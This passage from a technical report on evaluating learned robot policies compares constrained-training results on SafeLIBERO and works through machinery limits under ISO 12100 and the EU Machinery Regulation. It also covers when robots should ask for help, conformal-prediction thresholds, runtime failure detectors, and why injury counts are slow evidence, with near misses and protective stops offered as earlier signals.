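The weight $\eta$ rises when the average safety cost $\bar c$ is above the cap $d$ and falls when it is below. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight changes. This rule removes the need to guess the final weight, but it also relaxes the penalty whenever a policy is safer than the cap requires.

In *SafeDojo*, a robot arm practises inside a learned video model that predicts what each movement would look like, so its mistakes there break nothing. One program uses the predicted images to estimate whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle. The researchers compared this with other methods on SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles. All the policies started from the same model. The table gives average percentages for the tasks with an obstacle near the target, and the last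 column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying collision-free demonstrations | 52.12 | 39.00 | 13.12 |
| Practice with a reward for success only (PPO) | 54.12 | 39.88 | 14.24 |
| Practice in a video model, no safety constraint (WMPO) | 60.62 | 44.88 | 15.74 |
| Safety filter while the robot runs (AEGIS) | 32.38 | 28.50 | 3.88 |
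| Constrained practice without a video model (SafeVLA) | 54.25 | 45.00 | 9.25 |
| Constrained practice in a video model (SafeDojo) | 64.50 | 53.25 | 11.25 |

The most direct evidence for constrained training comes from comparing SafeVLA with PPO. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which uses a constrained Markov decision process. In this comparison, SafeVLA had almost the same success rate as PPO with the plain reward, but about a third fewer unsafe successes.

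SafeDojo has the highest safe success rate, but it also has more unsafe successes than SafeVLA. Its lead comes from completing more tasks, since about 17% of successes were unsafe with either method. A buyer who accepts no more than 10 unsafe successes per 100 attempts would choose SafeVLA, and one who accepts no more than 5 could choose only AEGIS. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions not used in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had nearly equal safe success rates of 49.6% and 49.5%.

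AEGIS comes from *VLSA* (2025), which argues that training of this kind makes safety a soft objective and can't enforce a limit while the robot is running. AEGIS therefore corrects the policy's movements as they happen. In this comparison, it prevented most unsafe successes but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. A competing team produced these figures, and AEGIS needs precise geometry and camera calibration, so it might perform better with a better setup.

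The starting weight still matters when the weight is adjusted automatically. On one task, *SafeDojo* reports a safe success rate of 58% when the weight started at 0.2, but only 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value. Training without the safety constraint lowered the ordinary success rate on that task from 60% to 40%. *SafeDojo* attributes this drop to shortcuts through an obstacle, which can block the arm or loosen its grasp. Safety and task success can therefore improve together when an unsafe movement also tends to ruin the task.

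On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo averaged 76% success and 70% safe success over five tasks, the best of the methods the researchers tried, although they ran only a small number of trials. The safety labels recorded only whether the robot hit an obstacle, so a light brush and a hard blow counted the same. The researchers selected a policy with a predicted cost of 0.101, well under the cap of 0.2, but that prediction applies inside the video model, and they don't claim that it holds in use.

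A simpler approach is to train only on safe examples. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on 40 demonstrations per task, all successful and free of violations. The safe success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from near zero to 29.8%. More examples of the same kind helped on the crowded tableware tasks but not on the cabinet tasks, where no policy's safe success rate reached 2%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the cabinet tasks may need demonstrations of near failures and recoveries, which flawless runs don't include.

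## Measuring capability limits and rare harms

A safe success rate applies only to the kinds of task and surroundings tested. Site operators therefore also need to know the limits of that testing and how often the robot works outside them.

### Stating the limits

The manufacturer of a conventional machine writes down its limits. The manual for a delivery cart might limit it to loads of 50 kg, a speed of 1 m/s, and dry, level floors, and allow only trained staff to load it.

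Under ISO 12100, the general international standard on risk assessment for machines, the designer determines the "limits of the machinery" before looking for hazards. These include limits on use (who will operate the machine, with what training, and who else may be nearby), space (how far it moves and how much room people need) and time (how long parts last between services). The designer also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as somebody riding on a robotic cart. A designer who assumed trained adults will not have assessed the risk to a confused patient, so using the cart on a dementia ward would need a new assessment.

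The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets mandatory health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. Under its Annex III, the manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. The instructions must include the proper use and the precautions to take. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), and machines that reach the EU market before then must meet a 2006 directive instead. Some summaries still give the original date of 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed.

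The regulation also covers "substantial modification" of a machine already on the market, including changes to its software. But a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that increases a risk counts only if it requires certain further protection, such as a new guard that requires changing the existing safety controls. Whether unlocking a higher speed in software is a substantial modification therefore depends on what protection the higher speed needs.

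These rules mainly concern the machine's design, so a robot that complies with them can still spend much of its day outside its limits. A site could measure this directly:

$$\text{out-of-limits share}=\frac{\text{tasks in which at least one stated limit was exceeded}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Suppose the cart makes 2,000 trips in a month. It is overloaded on 60 of them and crosses a wet floor on 50, and 10 trips have both problems. That makes 100 trips outside the limits, or 5%. For a machine that runs continuously, counting hours would work better than counting tasks.

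This measure counts a load of 51 kg the same as one of 90 kg. If nobody records wet floors, the share falls to 3% even though conditions have not changed. A manufacturer can also lower the share by stating wider limits without testing them, so each limit should come with test evidence.

Learned policies have no obvious equivalent of a rated load. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, cites success rates of 80% to 90% for vision-language-action models on familiar tasks, but only 30% to 60% on unfamiliar ones. A developer could list the tasks, objects and lighting conditions in the tests and treat everything else as outside the limits. This would exclude many easy tasks, but the site using the robot would at least know which of its results are backed by testing.

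### When a robot asks for help

Most success rates give a robot no credit for asking for help when it reaches the limit of its capability. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials on a low-cost robot arm and counted a trial as successful only if nobody intervened. Under that rule, a robot that asked for help would score no better than one that dropped the object.

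Measuring throughput can also penalise robots for asking for help. In a hypothetical example, two robots each receive the same 100 tasks. An attempt takes one minute, but a robot that asks for help waits two minutes for someone to take the task away.

| | Never asks | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 88 |
| Tasks handed to staff | 0 | 12 |
| Harmful errors | 8 | 1 |
| Robot's own successes | 92 | 87 |
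| Robot's time | 100 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Successes per hour | 55.2 | 46.6 |

The robot that asks for help makes one harmful error instead of eight, but its throughput is 16% lower. If the evaluator also credits it with the 12 tasks that staff finish, its throughput rises to 53 tasks an hour, which is still below the other robot's. If the evaluator counts only the tasks it completes itself, it would match the other robot's throughput only if someone arrived within about 33 seconds of each request.

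Neither throughput figure includes the cost to staff. Suppose a person needs $h$ minutes to do a task the robot has handed over, and $c$ minutes to put right a harmful error. The robot that never asks costs $8c$ staff minutes, and the one that asks costs $12h+c$. Asking saves staff time if

$$7c>12h$$

or in other words if an error takes more than about 1.7 times as long to deal with as a handover. With handovers of five minutes, the threshold is 8.6 minutes per error.

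If the errors are scratched boxes that take three minutes each to repack, the robot that never asks uses 24 minutes of staff time and the robot that asks uses 63. A warehouse could reasonably prefer the first. If the errors are medicines delivered to the wrong bed, and each takes half an hour to sort out, the robot that never asks uses 240 minutes and the robot that asks uses 90. These figures exclude the harm to patients, which might justify asking even when it takes more staff time.

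Asking also requires enough people to answer. Ten of these robots would generate 600 minutes of staff work every 112 minutes, enough to occupy more than five people. With only two people, requests would pile up and the robots would stand idle, which would give the manager a reason to make them ask less often.

How often a robot should ask is usually adjustable, because the developer can set how confident it must be before it attempts a task. A curve of error rate against the share of tasks attempted shows what each setting would do:

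$$\text{share attempted}=\frac{\text{tasks attempted}}{\text{tasks offered}}\qquad\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{harmful errors}}{\text{tasks attempted}}$$

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 tasks. If it attempts all of them, it makes 80 harmful errors, an error rate of 8%. With a stricter setting, it attempts 880 and makes 10 errors (1.1%). With an even stricter one, it attempts 700 and makes 4 errors (0.6%). Declining the first 120 tasks prevents 70 errors, or one for every 1.7 tasks declined. Declining the next 180 prevents only six more, or one for every 30. A hospital might accept that trade-off to avoid medication errors, but a warehouse probably wouldn't accept it to avoid scratched boxes.

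The curve also shows whether the robot's confidence predicts its errors. If the robot asked for help at random, the error rate on the tasks it kept would stay near 8% however many it handed over.

### Using conformal prediction to decide when to ask

Language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a rule such as "ask if confidence is below 80%" may not produce the intended error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past errors. Its system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. The robot's instructions can be ambiguous, as when somebody tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

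1. Before deployment, the developer collects $N$ example situations and labels the correct action in each.
2. For each example, the language model lists possible actions and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The developer calculates a score for each example, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model was confident in the wrong thing or unsure.
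4. If the acceptable failure rate is $\epsilon$, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action in which the model's confidence is at least $1-\hat q$. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 19 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th score. Suppose that score is 0.7, so the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

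The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the correct action is among those kept})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in a ranking with the 19 example scores. Only two of those positions are above the 18th-lowest example score, so the robot discards the correct action at most 10% of the time. This limit holds even when the model's confidences are badly wrong, although the robot then asks more often.

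In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. KnowNo succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. A version that never asked succeeded in 38%. KnowNo's guarantee covers the success rate but doesn't limit the number of requests, so a robot that asked about everything could satisfy it.

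The guarantee also depends on assumptions that may not hold at a real site. New situations must resemble the examples, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. The last assumption often failed in an office kitchen, where KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a robot could meet a 95% target while making nearly all its errors in one rare and dangerous situation.

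### Detecting failure during a movement

A robot may choose the right action and still lose its grip halfway through. Researchers have developed detectors that monitor learned policies for signs of failure while the robot moves, so that it can stop or ask for help.

*SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's internal features, the numbers it computes while choosing a movement. The network produces a failure score at each moment, and the detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version averaged a ROC-AUC of 78. This means that, given one failed run and one successful run at random, it would score the failed run higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

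*SAFE* sets the threshold with a form of conformal prediction, using only successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method and explains that it guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful runs, provided that new runs resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

An alarm also has to come in time. *SAFE* learns from whole runs, so it treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even the beginning, when the robot was still working normally. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gives examples where this made the alarm come too early or too late. Its detector first learns from warning signs in the movement commands, such as successive plans that disagree, very small movements and erratic large ones. People then label exactly when failure starts in the runs the detector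 is least certain about.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count an alarm as early only if it comes by the moment the mistake becomes apparent. Their detector learns from the part of a failed run before that moment. They averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. For skills missing from the training data, their detector caught 39% and an LSTM version of *SAFE* caught 30%. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, the figures were 26% and 25%, so even the best detector in that test failed to catch most failures in time. An AI model judged from video when each failure began, which adds some uncertainty to these figures.

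The same researchers also tried to limit false alarms and missed failures together. Their method searches for a threshold that meets a target for each, and gives none if it can't find one. A common alternative always gives a threshold, but on unfamiliar tasks it met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs (each a fresh round of training and testing). The new method met its target in 40% to 86% of the runs for which it gave a threshold. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, which may have been the hardest. Getting no threshold is still useful, because it shows the developer before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

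Even an accurate detector can annoy staff if failures are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail, $\beta$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm and $\alpha$ the share of successes that do. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 70% of failed runs ($\beta$) and 20% of successful ones ($\alpha$). If the robot fails in 40% of its runs, 70% of the alarms are genuine, but if it fails in 8%, only 23% are. As the robot improves, a growing share of alarms will be false unless the developer also improves the detector, and staff may start to ignore all alarms.

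Detectors also get worse when the workplace differs from the data used to build them. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE* on a real arm with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. Adding runs with varied scenes and reworded instructions to *SAFE*'s training and calibration data raised its separation score from 0.26 to 0.38 for one policy and from 0.55 to 0.67 for another. These scores come from a limited set of thresholds, so they aren't comparable with the 78 reported by *SAFE*. For the first policy, the improved detector still did worse on F1, another common measure, than a rule that always predicted failure (0.54 against 0.73). That rule is hard to beat on F1 because more than half of the policy's runs failed.

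These detectors are useful as an extra trigger for stopping the robot, but they are too unreliable to replace a force limit or a protective field. They also predict whether the task will fail, so they may give no warning when the robot completes the task unsafely.

### Why injury counts come too late

A new deployment will usually have no injuries in its first months, whether or not it is safe. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. That chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3, so after $n$ hours without an injury, the upper 95% limit on the rate is

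$$\lambda\le\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 quiet hours, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours.

US warehouses had 4.4 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, down from 4.6 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below this average, which is per 200,000 hours worked, a site with no injuries needs

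$$n=\frac{3\times200{,}000}{4.4}\approx136{,}000\text{ hours}$$

That is 68 years of full-time work for one person, or nearly three and a half years for 20 people working beside the robots, with no recordable injuries. One injury in that time raises the requirement to about 216,000 hours.

Serious injury rates take even longer to measure. In 2024, warehouses had 1.5 injuries and illnesses that led to days away from work per 100 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. A site would need 400,000 hours without a case to show a lower rate.

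An increase in risk can also take a long time to show up in injury counts. At the average rate, 20 workers would have 0.9 injuries a year. If a higher speed doubled the risk, they would have about 1.8, but there would still be a 47% chance of one injury or none in the first year. By then the developer may have updated the policy several times, and hours worked beside the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

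Pooling injury data from several sites shortens the wait if they use the same robots in the same way. A site can also start with a robot type that has a long record elsewhere. Otherwise it has to rely on events that happen more often than injuries.

### Earlier warning signs

**Near misses** are events that could have hurt somebody but did not. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the European Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks before sale. However, near-miss counts depend on people's willingness to report. *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's*, a trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, claims about 600 unreported near misses for every recorded injury at a loading dock, but it doesn't name the research. A site shouldn't use such a ratio to estimate injuries from near misses.

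An organization that uses robots can estimate how many near misses its staff fail to report. Suppose staff report 30 near misses in a month, and a reviewer who watches a sample of video finds 40, of which staff had reported 10. Staff seem to report about a quarter of near misses, so the true total is probably around 120. This assumes that whether staff report an event is unrelated to whether the reviewer finds it. If staff mostly report the dramatic events that a reviewer also notices, the true total is higher. A manager who sets a target for near misses should repeat this check, since the target may lead staff to report fewer of them.

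Protective stops are easy to log automatically but hard to interpret. Fewer stops may mean that people have found a better route past the robot, or that somebody has shrunk the protective field or made the sensor less sensitive. To help tell these apart, a site can divide the number of stops by the number of times people enter the monitored area while the robot is moving. That ratio should stay close to one. A separate camera can count the entries, and a technician can check the scanner regularly with a test object. The site should also record every change to the safety settings.

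**Time inside the separation distance** is the number of seconds per hour that a person is closer to the moving robot than the required distance. It is a closer measure of danger than the number of stops, and it can reveal a problem before the robot touches anyone. But a site can lower the figure by assuming a slower walking speed, which shortens the required distance, and a slow camera can miss brief approaches. If the site publishes its assumed speed and keeps the raw distances, an inspector can repeat the calculation with the standard's 1.6 m/s.

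**Interventions per hour** should include every time a person corrects, restarts or rescues the robot, as well as the help it asks for. Staff can keep the figure low without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, a worker who turns each box so the gripper can reach it may think of this as tidying. Observing a few shifts, or asking staff to leave the robot alone for an hour where that is safe, would show how much help it usually gets. Yu and Qiu also measure a recovery rate, the share of failures from which the robot recovers. If interventions fall but the robot fails as often as before and recovers no better, staff have probably stopped recording their help.

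Managers should be careful about setting targets for any of these figures. A worker who has to justify each intervention may hesitate before pressing the stop button. The four figures also mostly concern contact with the robot, so all of them could improve while pickers' shoulders get worse. To monitor that risk, a site would need to track each person's repetitions per shift and regularly ask workers about pain.

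### Figures to report together

A site could publish the following figures every month, for each robot type and software version.

| Measure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Successful tasks | Scheduled hours, including stops and waiting |
| Safe successes and harmful errors | Tasks attempted |
| Tasks outside the stated limits | All tasks |
| Help requests, other interventions and staff minutes spent on them | Tasks offered to the robot |
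| Protective stops | Entries into the monitored area while the robot is moving |
| Time inside the separation distance | Hours with people near the robot |
| Shifts above the work-rate limit | All shifts worked beside robots |
| Near misses and recordable injuries | Hours worked beside robots, with the upper 95% limit for injuries |

If successful tasks per hour rise by 10% after an update and the other metrics stay level, the gain is probably real. If protective stops per entry fall at the same time, the scanner should be checked before the gain is accepted.
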